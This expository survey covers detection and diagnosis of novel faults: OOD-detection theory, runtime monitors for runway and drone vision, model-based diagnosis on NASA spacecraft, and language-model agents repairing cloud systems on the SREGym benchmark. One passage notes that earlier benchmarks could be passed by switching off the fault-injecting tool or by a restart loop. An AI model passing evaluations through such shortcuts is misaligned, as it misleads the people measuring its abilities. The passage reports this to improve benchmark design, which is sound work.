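The condition requires a single rule to do as well as possible on familiar and new inputs at once, without trading false alarms against missed novelties. It generally fails when the same input could be either familiar or new. Suppose a bearing temperature of 80 degrees sometimes results from hot weather and sometimes from a new fault. The best way to treat that reading depends on how common each cause is, and familiar examples contain no information about how common new faults are.

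The stuck gauges in the nuclear experiment are a case of overlap. A working gauge could also show a water level of 14% or 16%, so a detector that uses only single readings could not learn to reject those values. A detector that also used changes over time might do better, because a real water level would not stay constant while the water boiled away. Whether novel and familiar inputs overlap therefore depends partly on what engineers choose to measure.

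Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could be both familiar and novel. For example, familiar temperatures might end at some unknown point, with novel ones beginning immediately above it. If the highest temperature in the training data is 79.9 degrees, the data do not show whether 80.5 is a normal value that has not come up yet or the first sign of a new fault.

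In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended this negative result to a weaker definition of learning and identified assumptions that make detection possible. One is that novel inputs lie more than a known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also possible if novel and familiar inputs do not overlap and their probability densities change smoothly. To work out in advance how many examples they need, engineers must also know an upper limit on the size of the familiar region.

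These theorems show that a detector's success depends on where novel inputs lie, which cannot be determined from familiar data alone. They do not show that detectors fail in practice. Assuming a minimum distance between novel and familiar inputs is plausible for a camera covered in mud, but much less plausible for a new fault whose early symptoms resemble normal wear.

Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the training data in content and style, and that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) repeats that advice and extends the analysis to AUROC, a common measure of detector performance. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random novel input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

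### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure something other than novelty. Learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't require a network to develop features that distinguish an aeroplane from both, so it may confidently label an aeroplane "cat". The researchers trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.54. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, detectors that used logits missed more than 60% of novel images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

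A classifier can also be uncertain about inputs that are not novel. ImageNet contains many photographs of several objects, for which more than one label would be right. Logit-based detectors could barely separate these familiar photographs from novel ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

Obvious remedies, such as training a classifier with an extra "unseen" class, did not solve the problem of recognising new situations. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unseen, because they resemble cups, but it did not recognise hamsters and mice as unseen.

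Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. To find the best any detector could do with a model's features, the researchers trained a classifier on both familiar and novel images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of novel images, where 1 is perfect. The practical detectors did worse.

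This critique applies mainly to detectors built on a model of the known classes. General-purpose models offer another approach because they can describe an event that no one has listed in advance. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the likely causes of robot failures from recordings. A second model sorted the descriptions into groups and flagged any that fitted none of them, which might be new kinds of failure or just rare or ambiguous ones. According to an AI judge, the described cause agreed with the experts' explanation for 76% of simulated kitchen failures but only 57% of real ones. Newer models may do better, but a wrong description can cause a new failure to be mistaken for a known one, or the reverse.

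Another objection is that even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a model's mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones. When the researchers brightened test photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first step as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for each mistake it prevented.

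Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of which test images were novel, and tried it on 54 combinations of dataset and network. Even when the novel images showed objects of unknown classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were distorted or manipulated to deceive the classifier.

The objection is weaker for faults of unknown type than for machine vision in general. If a fault is not on the classifier's list, every label the classifier can assign is wrong, so detecting that the fault is unfamiliar also detects the error. With unknown classes, the only errors the perfect detector missed were mistakes on familiar images. But when an input is unfamiliar only because it shows a bright day or a strange building, the model may well be right, and an alarm then has drawbacks and no benefit.

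Examining a model's internal representations is one way to detect its actual mistakes more directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a camera-based landing system's prediction when the network's internal representation lacks the features its predictions normally rely on. This check could catch an error even if the image looked ordinary and the network's confidence was high.

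### Two experiments in aviation

A system may need several monitors because a model can be unable to handle an input for different reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three: the input may fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the training data may barely cover it, or the model itself may not have learned to handle it. For example, a traffic-sign reader may have failed to learn a particular sign because of how its developers set up the training.

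In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for each of these three gaps and tested the monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its grey levels are) and number of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third monitor compared numbers from the network's last layer with those from its correct detections in training. The researchers counted the network as wrong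 on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a runway where there was none.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the network's errors. Each caught mostly different errors, which supports the case for using several. But to do this they rejected 41% of the 2,212 images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, not much less than the monitors' 9.7%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images without any monitor.

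The monitor of the model's behaviour did nearly twice as well as random rejection, and the other two did only slightly better than random. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because it is supposed to reject images from outside the approach limits even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the combined system rejects too many good images for safety-critical use.

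A second experiment used images degraded with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, but the monitor of the model's behaviour caught only 6% of the errors. The behaviour monitor takes its data from inside the network, so noise that disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the input monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

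Its four image properties came from a flight test at the German Aerospace Center, described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The test used a drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people. A network on board looked for people on the landing area, while monitors checked the image quality and whether the flight stayed within the operational design domain (ODD), in line with European aviation guidance. The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. On twelve flights in October 2022, the team sometimes kept to these limits and sometimes broke them on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

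The flights produced 6,993 images, of which the researchers labelled a random 587 by hand. Over all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. For images from inside the ODD alone, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. The ODD limits made a much bigger difference here than in the runway study, probably because the drone broke them by a wide margin. At 80 metres, a person covers very few pixels. Even inside the ODD, where an ODD monitor gives no warning, the network missed about one mannequin in eight.

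These flights tested only conditions that the team had listed in advance. The last flight came closer to an unexpected fault. Three layers of transparent tape on the lens blurred the picture, while altitude, speed and camera angle stayed within the limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on normal flights, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 for the blurred images and at least 0.1 for the clear ones.

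The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so the test did not cover what the aircraft should do after such an alarm. The researchers had also chosen the four properties after interviewing experts in machine perception, who were likely to think of blur. The monitor would have missed a fault that changed none of the four, such as a video feed that lagged by several seconds.

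## Diagnosis from an explicit model of the machine

If the cage in a ball bearing cracks, a detector may flag the readings as unfamiliar without identifying the fault, and a classifier can't identify it either unless "cracked cage" is on its list. Model-based diagnosis can work without a list of faults. Engineers describe how each component behaves when it works, and a program looks for components whose failure would explain why the measurements differ from that description.

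*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents one of the best-known programs of this kind, the General Diagnostic Engine. It allows for any number of simultaneous faults, whereas earlier programs looked for a single broken component that would explain every symptom. Its approach is called consistency-based diagnosis because a diagnosis is a set of faults that makes the model consistent with the measurements.

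### A circuit with a wrong sum

The textbook example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders:

| Component | Calculation | Expected output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | 6 | – |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| A1 | M1 + M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | M2 + M3 | 12 | 12 |

The program first predicts each output from the inputs and compares it with the measurement. The prediction of 12 for A1 depends on M1, M2 and A1 all working. Since the measured value is 10, at least one of those three must be broken. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a conflict.

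A2's output matches the predicted value but still leads to a conflict. If M1 and A1 work, M2's output must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2's output must be 4 + 6 = 10, but it is 12. A1, A2, M1 and M3 therefore cannot all be working. This reasoning infers one of A1's inputs from its output, which is valid because the description of an adder relates all three values regardless of the direction in which the signal flows.

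A diagnosis has to include at least one component from every conflict. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) gives the general rule: the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of all minimal conflicts. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside it would do. A1 and M1 belong to both conflicts, so either could explain everything alone. M2 belongs to only one, so it needs a partner from the other, either A2 or M3. That leaves four minimal diagnoses:

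- A1 alone
- M1 alone
- A2 and M2
- M2 and M3

In both pairs, M2 outputs 4 instead of 6, which lowers A1's sum to 10, and the other fault happens to restore A2's sum to 12. For example, M3 might output 8.

Five components, each either working or broken, give 32 possible combinations. The two measurements rule out five of these, and each of the other 27 contains at least one of the four minimal diagnoses. The program can therefore store four sets instead of 27, and this reduction grows quickly with the size of the machine.

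### Choosing what to measure next

The program needs probabilities to choose between the diagnoses. Suppose each component independently has a 1% chance of being broken. Before any measurement, the chance that only A1 is broken is 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.0096. The chance that only A2 and M2 are broken is 0.01² × 0.99³ ≈ 0.000097, 99 times smaller.

The program then looks for the measurement that will reduce its uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of the remaining diagnoses:

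H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

H is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the average H that would remain afterwards, and it recommends the measurement with the lowest average. In the circuit, it recommends measuring the output of M1, which should be 4 if only M1 is broken and 6 if only A1 is.

De Kleer and Williams followed the procedure through a case in which A2 and M2 were both broken:

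| Measurement | Value | Leading diagnosis afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing broken | 95.1% |
| Output of A1 | 10 | A1, M1 or M2 alone | 32.3% each |
| Output of A2 | 12 | A1 or M1 alone | 47.8% each |
| Output of M1 | 6 | A1 alone | 94.2% |
| Output of M2 | 4 | M2 and at least one other | 100% |
| Output of M3 | 6 | A2 and M2 alone | 97.0% |

The program eventually reached the right diagnosis, even though the two faults partly hid each other. But after three measurements it assigned a 94.2% probability to a wrong diagnosis and less than 1% to the right one. The paper suggests that diagnosis can stop when one candidate reaches about 90%, or later if a mistake would be serious, but an engineer who stopped at 90% in this case would have replaced a working adder.

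### Combinations that nobody listed

The program derived the pair A2 and M2 from the conflicts, although its input did not list that joint failure, or an output of 4 from M2, as a possibility. A classifier would have to learn each such pair from examples, but model-based diagnosis needs only a description of how each component behaves when it works. It can therefore diagnose new combinations of faults, at least when their effects follow from the model.

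The program can also partly diagnose faults of an unknown type. If an unknown reaction with the coolant damages a seal, and the model specifies that the seal should hold pressure, the program can identify the seal as broken. It will not discover the reaction, though, so a mechanic may fit an identical seal and see it fail too.

Each extra component doubles the number of combinations to search, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially. De Kleer and Williams argue that in practice it grows with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, because one, two or three faults can usually explain a symptom.

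### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft suited the method because they must operate for years with nobody there to repair them. In *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (1996), Williams and Nayak argued that a spacecraft could face far too many failure scenarios for engineers to program a response to each before launch. Their diagnosis engine, Livingstone, gave each component a set of modes. A valve driver, for example, could be on, off, failed, or in a fault state that a reset would clear. The engine searched for the most probable combination of modes that fitted both the commands and the sensor readings. It used the same model to choose a recovery, such as opening the valves to a second engine when the first overheated.

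The researchers tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components averaging 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations of modes. Each time a combination contradicted the readings, the engine identified the conflict and skipped every other combination that contained it. In seven failure scenarios, it checked only 4 to 16 combinations to identify the likely faults. It usually returned two possible explanations because the craft had too few sensors to distinguish them. Williams and Nayak report that the full control system, which included Livingstone, also coped with unanticipated bugs in the simulator.

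In May 1999, NASA used Livingstone to diagnose faults on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, as part of an experiment called Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive issued the commands, and Livingstone tracked the state of the craft. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four simulated failures. When a camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, and it correctly attributed a false reading to a sensor instead of the device the sensor measured. When a thruster was stuck off, it switched to another set of thrusters.

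These successes provide little evidence about novel failures, because all four failures were known faults that the engineers had prepared for. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team had designed most of the scenarios in 1997 and had tested Livingstone on the ground against hundreds of the most likely failures.

At 7 a.m. on 18 May, less than a day into the experiment, Remote Agent did not switch off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was safe. Controllers retrieved diagnostic data and halted the experiment at 4.10 that afternoon, as SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports.

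The cause was a timing bug in the executive. Two threads, or parts of the program running at the same time, exchanged signals without the protection needed to keep them from interfering with each other. With unlucky timing, each would wait forever for a signal from the other. The team had never seen this happen in about 3,000 runs on the ground. Livingstone could hardly have found the fault, because its model described the spacecraft and not the executive. The ion engine was also still obeying its last command, so the readings agreed with the commands and Livingstone had no conflict to reason from.

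Remote Agent provided useful help, but people made the diagnosis, tracing the bug by late that afternoon. JPL gave Remote Agent much of the credit for supplying the clues, and one of its developers said that it had provided a list of possible reasons. Nayak and colleagues report that the team also gathered more information by sending low-level commands to the executive.

The team wrote a correction, but mission managers decided it had not been tested enough to send. Instead, they allowed a new six-hour run of the original software on 21 May, which met the remaining objectives. During this run, other software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the craft's state was then wrong, though the error turned out to be harmless.

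### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

Livingstone 2, a rewritten engine, had a longer trial on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite from September 2004. It could keep several explanations open and revise them as new readings arrived. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, gives an example in which a camera cover was commanded to open, but a sensor reported that it was not fully open. Either the sensor had failed or the cover had stuck halfway. When the satellite then commanded the cover to close, another sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have moved, so the only remaining explanation was a fault in the first sensor.

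*Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, by Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, reports that Livingstone 2 passed 16 of 17 scenarios in orbit. Two scenarios had no faults, and the other 15 had one simulated fault each. The problem in the scenario it didn't pass had already appeared in ground tests. The satellite enabled a data gate and disabled it again before any reading could show whether the gate had responded, so Livingstone 2 had no evidence of a fault. The result is encouraging, but the engineers had already included every simulated fault mode in the model.

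Livingstone 2 then monitored the satellite for at least 143 days, during which no component in its model failed. A few components had failed earlier in the mission, but the model did not include them. The engine gave false alarms on two runs. In one case, an overloaded processor delayed the report of a command to switch on a motor, so Livingstone 2 first received the report that the motor had power. Neither flight therefore included a diagnosis of a real hardware fault, so the records cannot be used to estimate how reliably the engine diagnoses such faults.

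The satellite's ordinary protection system, by comparison, used rules that each checked one reading, such as the battery's charge, and responded when it crossed a limit. The rules were easy to write, inspect and switch off one at a time. But a single power fault could trigger many of them at once without revealing the common cause, and they could not detect a broken sensor. In its tests, Livingstone 2 identified the common cause of multiple symptoms and detected broken sensors.

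### Where the method breaks

An unlisted component or connection is a more serious problem than a component that breaks in an unlisted way. Suppose a drop of solder in the example circuit joins two wires that should be separate. The program would return sets of broken multipliers and adders even if all five components were working. De Kleer and Williams point out that a model can include the absence of short circuits as an assumption open to doubt. However, whoever builds the model has to think of short circuits first.

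Faults with a shared cause are also hard to diagnose this way. The burst engine on Qantas flight 32, for example, damaged several systems at once. If the program assumes that three components each have an independent 1% chance of being broken, it starts by giving their joint failure a probability of one in a million, even though a single explosion could easily break all three. A more realistic calculation would need large amounts of data on which faults occur together. In a massive failure, Livingstone 2 could run out of explanations within its search limits, and it then cleared the diagnosis.

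Model-based diagnosis also has trouble with faults that come and go. The General Diagnostic Engine assumes that a measured value stays the same, so it cannot diagnose intermittent faults like the brief false readings on Qantas flight 72. Livingstone 2 could track changes over time, but it could not recognise when an intermittent fault had gone away by itself. It also represented quantities only as categories, such as "open" and "closed", which is partly why its engineers left out the satellite's attitude control and power systems.

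The method treats the model as correct, so an error in the model can cause the program to report a fault in working hardware. If the modellers copy a mistake from the design, the program may find nothing wrong when the machine behaves as designed. Hayden and colleagues discuss the loss of Mars Polar Lander, whose engine probably shut down too early because a sensor falsely indicated touchdown. They argue that a model linking altitude to the landing gear would have exposed the contradiction. But engineers had written a requirement to ignore that sensor above 40 metres, and it never reached the software requirements. A diagnostic model would have helped only if its builders had not made the same omission.

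The diagnostic software can also be faulty, or depend on faulty software. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 and the late report on Earth Observing-1 both arose in the programs around Livingstone, not in the hardware it was monitoring.

Building the models is also laborious. On Earth Observing-1, a model of two imaging instruments and a data recorder took a year's work. When the satellite's planning software took on seven new activities, the team lacked the resources to model them fully and made only minimal changes. *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (Kurien and Moreno, 2010) examines why model-based diagnosis had not delivered the expected benefits on spacecraft. Its criticism carries weight because it comes from people who built and flew these systems, including Kurien, who had worked on Remote Agent, and because it draws on experience with several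 testbeds and flight experiments.

### The defenders' reply and current practice

Defenders of the method answer that a model can allow for unlisted faults. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) combined descriptions of known faults, which help to narrow the diagnosis and choose a repair, with the ability to identify a broken component without knowing how it fails. Livingstone's models covered other faults with an "unknown" mode. This mode predicts no readings, so no reading can contradict it, and engineers give it a low probability to stop it from displacing better explanations. In Williams and Nayak's circuit tests, that probability was 0.002, compared with 0.099 for outputs stuck at one value.

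The unknown mode is an advantage over a classifier that must choose from its list of known faults. When the recorder on Earth Observing-1 failed to record in one test, Livingstone 2 reported an unknown software fault. From this report, an engineer would know where to look, but not what to repair. The mode also doesn't help when the faulty component is missing from the model.

The reply to concerns about cost is that only the model has to change from one machine to the next. *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (Kurien and R-Moreno, 2008) describes the original attraction as a generic engine that could lead to self-repairing machines and lower costs. Livingstone 2 moved from two experimental space planes to a satellite with a new model each time, but the team had to redesign the timing software because the earlier version contained details of a particular vehicle. Hayden and colleagues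 expected models to scale better than separate rules, which took so much work that Earth Observing-1 flew with only some of the rules its engineers wanted. But they acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this advantage by modelling a very large system.

NASA is now trying to reduce the cost of model-based diagnosis by reusing the models that engineers make when they design a spacecraft. *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (NASA, August 2026) describes a demonstration for HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which one hub and eight small satellites will study turbulence in the solar wind. Qualtech Systems described the mission's main subsystems in SysML v2, a standard language for engineering designs, and its TEAMS software translated that description into a model of how faults arise and spread.

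The software used this fault model to generate tables of how each part could fail and with what effects, and fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. It also recommended where to put sensors. That could ease a problem with Livingstone, which had to use whatever sensors a finished spacecraft already had. NASA has also chosen TEAMS for vehicle management on Gateway, its planned station near the Moon.

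The HelioSwarm work used early design information long before flight, so it did not measure diagnostic accuracy or recovery from real faults. Generating the fault model from the design should keep the two consistent and save engineers from building the fault model separately. But any connection missing from the design model will also be missing from the fault trees.

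## Diagnosis by language-model agents

Model-based diagnosis needs a description of the machine, which is laborious to write. A language-model agent works without one, using general knowledge of machines and software from its training. If this broad knowledge can make up for a particular fault being missing from the training data, tests of these agents should show it.

### How an agent investigates

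An agent starts from a symptom, such as customers of an online shop being unable to log in. It forms a hypothesis, tests it with a query and uses the result to revise it. Its first hypothesis might be a fault in the login program, so it reads that program's log and finds many refused connections to the program that stores user accounts. Its next hypothesis is that the accounts program has crashed, but a status query shows it running normally. The agent then compares the network port the accounts program listens on with the port the login program connects to. The ports differ, so the agent reports a wrong port setting.

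Like a language-model agent, the General Diagnostic Engine alternated between prediction and measurement, but it kept track of every set of faults that fitted the measurements. An agent considers only the hypotheses it generates. It can therefore suggest causes that no modeller listed, such as a drop of solder joining two wires, but it can also overlook a common fault or stop as soon as one explanation seems to fit.

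The best data on how well language-model agents diagnose and repair faults come from cloud computing. A large website consists of many small programs, called microservices, which run on a group of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that assigns the programs to machines, starts them and restarts them. Researchers can build a working copy of such a system, inject a fault, have an agent try to fix it and check whether the service recovers. They can then rebuild the system and try another fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes 47 kinds of fault and 139 services in which to inject them, giving 3,623 workable pairs of fault and service.

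Cloud systems are also easy to investigate. Checking a setting or a log takes almost no effort, and 60–72% of the agents' tool calls in SREGym only read the state of the system. An agent in charge of a spacecraft or a pump would have far fewer readings, as Livingstone did, so success in the cloud may not carry over to machinery.

### The SREGym experiment

SREGym contains 90 problems for agents that do the work of site reliability engineers, the people who keep online services running. In each problem, an agent can search logs, performance measurements and records of individual requests, and run Kubernetes commands. It first submits a written diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair, but it is not told whether the diagnosis was right.

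A separate language model marks the diagnosis by comparing it with a description of the injected fault. The marking model answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault began, what it was and which parts of the system it affected. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass, so it fails if it gets all three questions on one topic wrong. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the marking model agreed with a human expert on 95. Ordinary programs mark the repair by checking whether the fault has gone and the system is healthy again.

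This design avoids weaknesses that Clark and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks injected symptoms, such as dropped network packets, that an agent could stop only by switching off the tool causing them. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent could find that tool running in the system and disable it. A loop that kept restarting programs until the alert cleared also solved eight of 18 repair problems in ITBench.

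The researchers tested Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had three attempts at every problem and at most 30 minutes per attempt:

| Agent | Language model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
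| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. The rate of correct diagnosis fell by about ten percentage points for three of the four combinations and by two points for Stratus with Kimi K2.5. Agents tended to treat the first anomaly they found as the cause, and noise made that anomaly more likely to be harmless.

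### Familiar faults and new kinds of failure

The 90 problems fall into three groups. Clark and colleagues took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and these mostly have a single fault in an application. Another 43 use similar faults in different applications and components. The remaining 13 have faults or patterns of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, including errors in hardware and failures with several interacting causes. The table gives the share of attempts in which both the diagnosis and the repair were right:

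| Agent | Noise | Ported (34) | Similar (43) | New (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| | Yes | 45.1% | 44.2% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code | No | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| | Yes | 52.0% | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| Codex | No | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| | Yes | 51.0% | 50.4% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |
| | Yes | 27.5% | 30.2% | 12.8% |

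The similar problems have the mildest grade of novelty, a known fault in a new place, and the agents handled them about as well as the ported ones. Without noise, the three stronger agents scored 33 to 46 percentage points lower on the new problems. Many of the new problems belong to the middle grade, in which known causes combine, and none is clearly a fault of unknown type.

One of the new problems simulates a disk that sometimes fails to read a file. The databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts without noise, and none of the nine diagnoses earned more than two of the nine marks. The agents never identified the type of fault. They blamed dropped connections from a neighbouring program, too many user requests, or application code that didn't handle the error properly. They never suggested checking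 the disk, although engineers routinely do so after such a message.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the agents do not understand how hardware affects the software above it. Ignorance is probably not the whole explanation, because researchers have published studies of this kind of disk error since at least 2007, and the training data of a model trained on much of the internet very likely included descriptions of it. The agents may have failed to consider the fault partly because their tools displayed the state of programs and requests, so checking the disk would have taken an extra step.

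Other new problems involve an overload that sustains itself, which engineers call a metastable failure. In one, a hotel-booking system receives 3,000 requests a second, and a bad setting makes each program give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and try again up to 30 times. The system handles this load until a brief shortage of processor time slows it. Requests then time out and are retried, which slows the system further and causes more timeouts. In the worst case, one second's requests lead to 90,000 retries. The overload continues after the processor shortage ends.

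Each of these problems combines an application fault with a resource limit that leaves the system vulnerable. The agents reliably found the application fault, which shows up in request records and settings. They almost never found the resource limit, because it produces no error message and has to be looked for. In one attempt Codex found the limit but dismissed the application fault as a side effect. No agent explained how the fault and the limit interacted.

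In an attempt at a related problem, the agent's diagnosis was even less accurate. A bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory, in a part of the system with little spare capacity. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, although the receiving program reported finishing its work in microseconds. It wrongly concluded that someone had installed a rule delaying network traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. It never looked at the memory setting, and it proposed repairs to the nonexistent rule instead of restarting the programs.

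### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

A correct diagnosis made a successful repair more likely, but it was neither sufficient nor necessary. Without noise, the agents repaired the system at these rates:

| Agent | After a correct diagnosis | After a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Code | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% |

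The gap somewhat overstates the value of diagnosis, because problems that are easy to diagnose are often easy to repair too. Clark and colleagues saw agents succeed after a wrong diagnosis in two ways. Sometimes the agent matched the symptom to a standard remedy that happened to work. In other cases it noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Stratus can undo a change that hasn't helped, which probably explains why it had the best repair rate.

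Successful repairs were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis on the new problems than on the ported ones. The percentages for the three stronger agents without noise imply that this happened in 44 of 68 successful repairs (65%) on the new problems and 40 of 226 (18%) on the ported ones. Claude Code repaired 74% of the new failures and 72% of the ported ones, but it diagnosed only 38% of the new failures correctly, so its poor combined score on them came from diagnosis alone.

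Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the repair. Any remedy that works is enough for customers who can't log in, just as a safe landing without a diagnosis was enough on Qantas flight 72. But an undiagnosed fault can return, as it did after Lion Air flight 43. In the overload problems, agents sometimes restored service by correcting the application setting and restarting the affected programs, without noticing the resource limit. If the limit stays in place, a different disturbance could start another overload.

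### How much weight the drop can bear

Thirteen problems is a very small sample. An agent made three attempts at each, but we learn less from repeated attempts at the same problem than from attempts at different ones. Claude Code got both diagnosis and repair right in 11 of 39 attempts without noise and in 19 of 39 with noise, even though noise ought to make a problem harder. It processed about 16% more text when there was noise, so longer investigations may have helped it, but much of the difference in success could be chance.

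With noise, Claude Code did almost as well on the new problems (48.7%) as on the ported ones (52.0%). Across both conditions, its success rate was 38% on new problems and 56% on ported ones, a much smaller gap than in the headline comparison. Stratus and Codex still did far worse on the new problems when there was noise. The drop is therefore probably real for most of these agents, but its size is uncertain.

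Its cause is uncertain too. The faults are new to this series of benchmarks, but the training data probably described all of them. Some of the new problems also have several causes and others produce few visible symptoms, which makes them harder regardless of novelty. An engineer might well find them harder to diagnose than a wrong port number. Clark and colleagues say that a human engineer would pursue several hypotheses at once, but no people took the test. The nuclear crews had difficulty giving up a wrong theory, which is some reason to doubt the claim.

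Better models have since overtaken these results, at least on a smaller set of problems. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, report scores on SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults. They work for Cognition, the company that makes the Devin agent. The scores again count only attempts in which both diagnosis and repair were right, and each is the best published for that model by 15 October 2026:

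| Language model | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall, CloudThinker | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

Both the agents and the models vary, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. But two agents reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so the low scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 aren't the limit of what agents can do.

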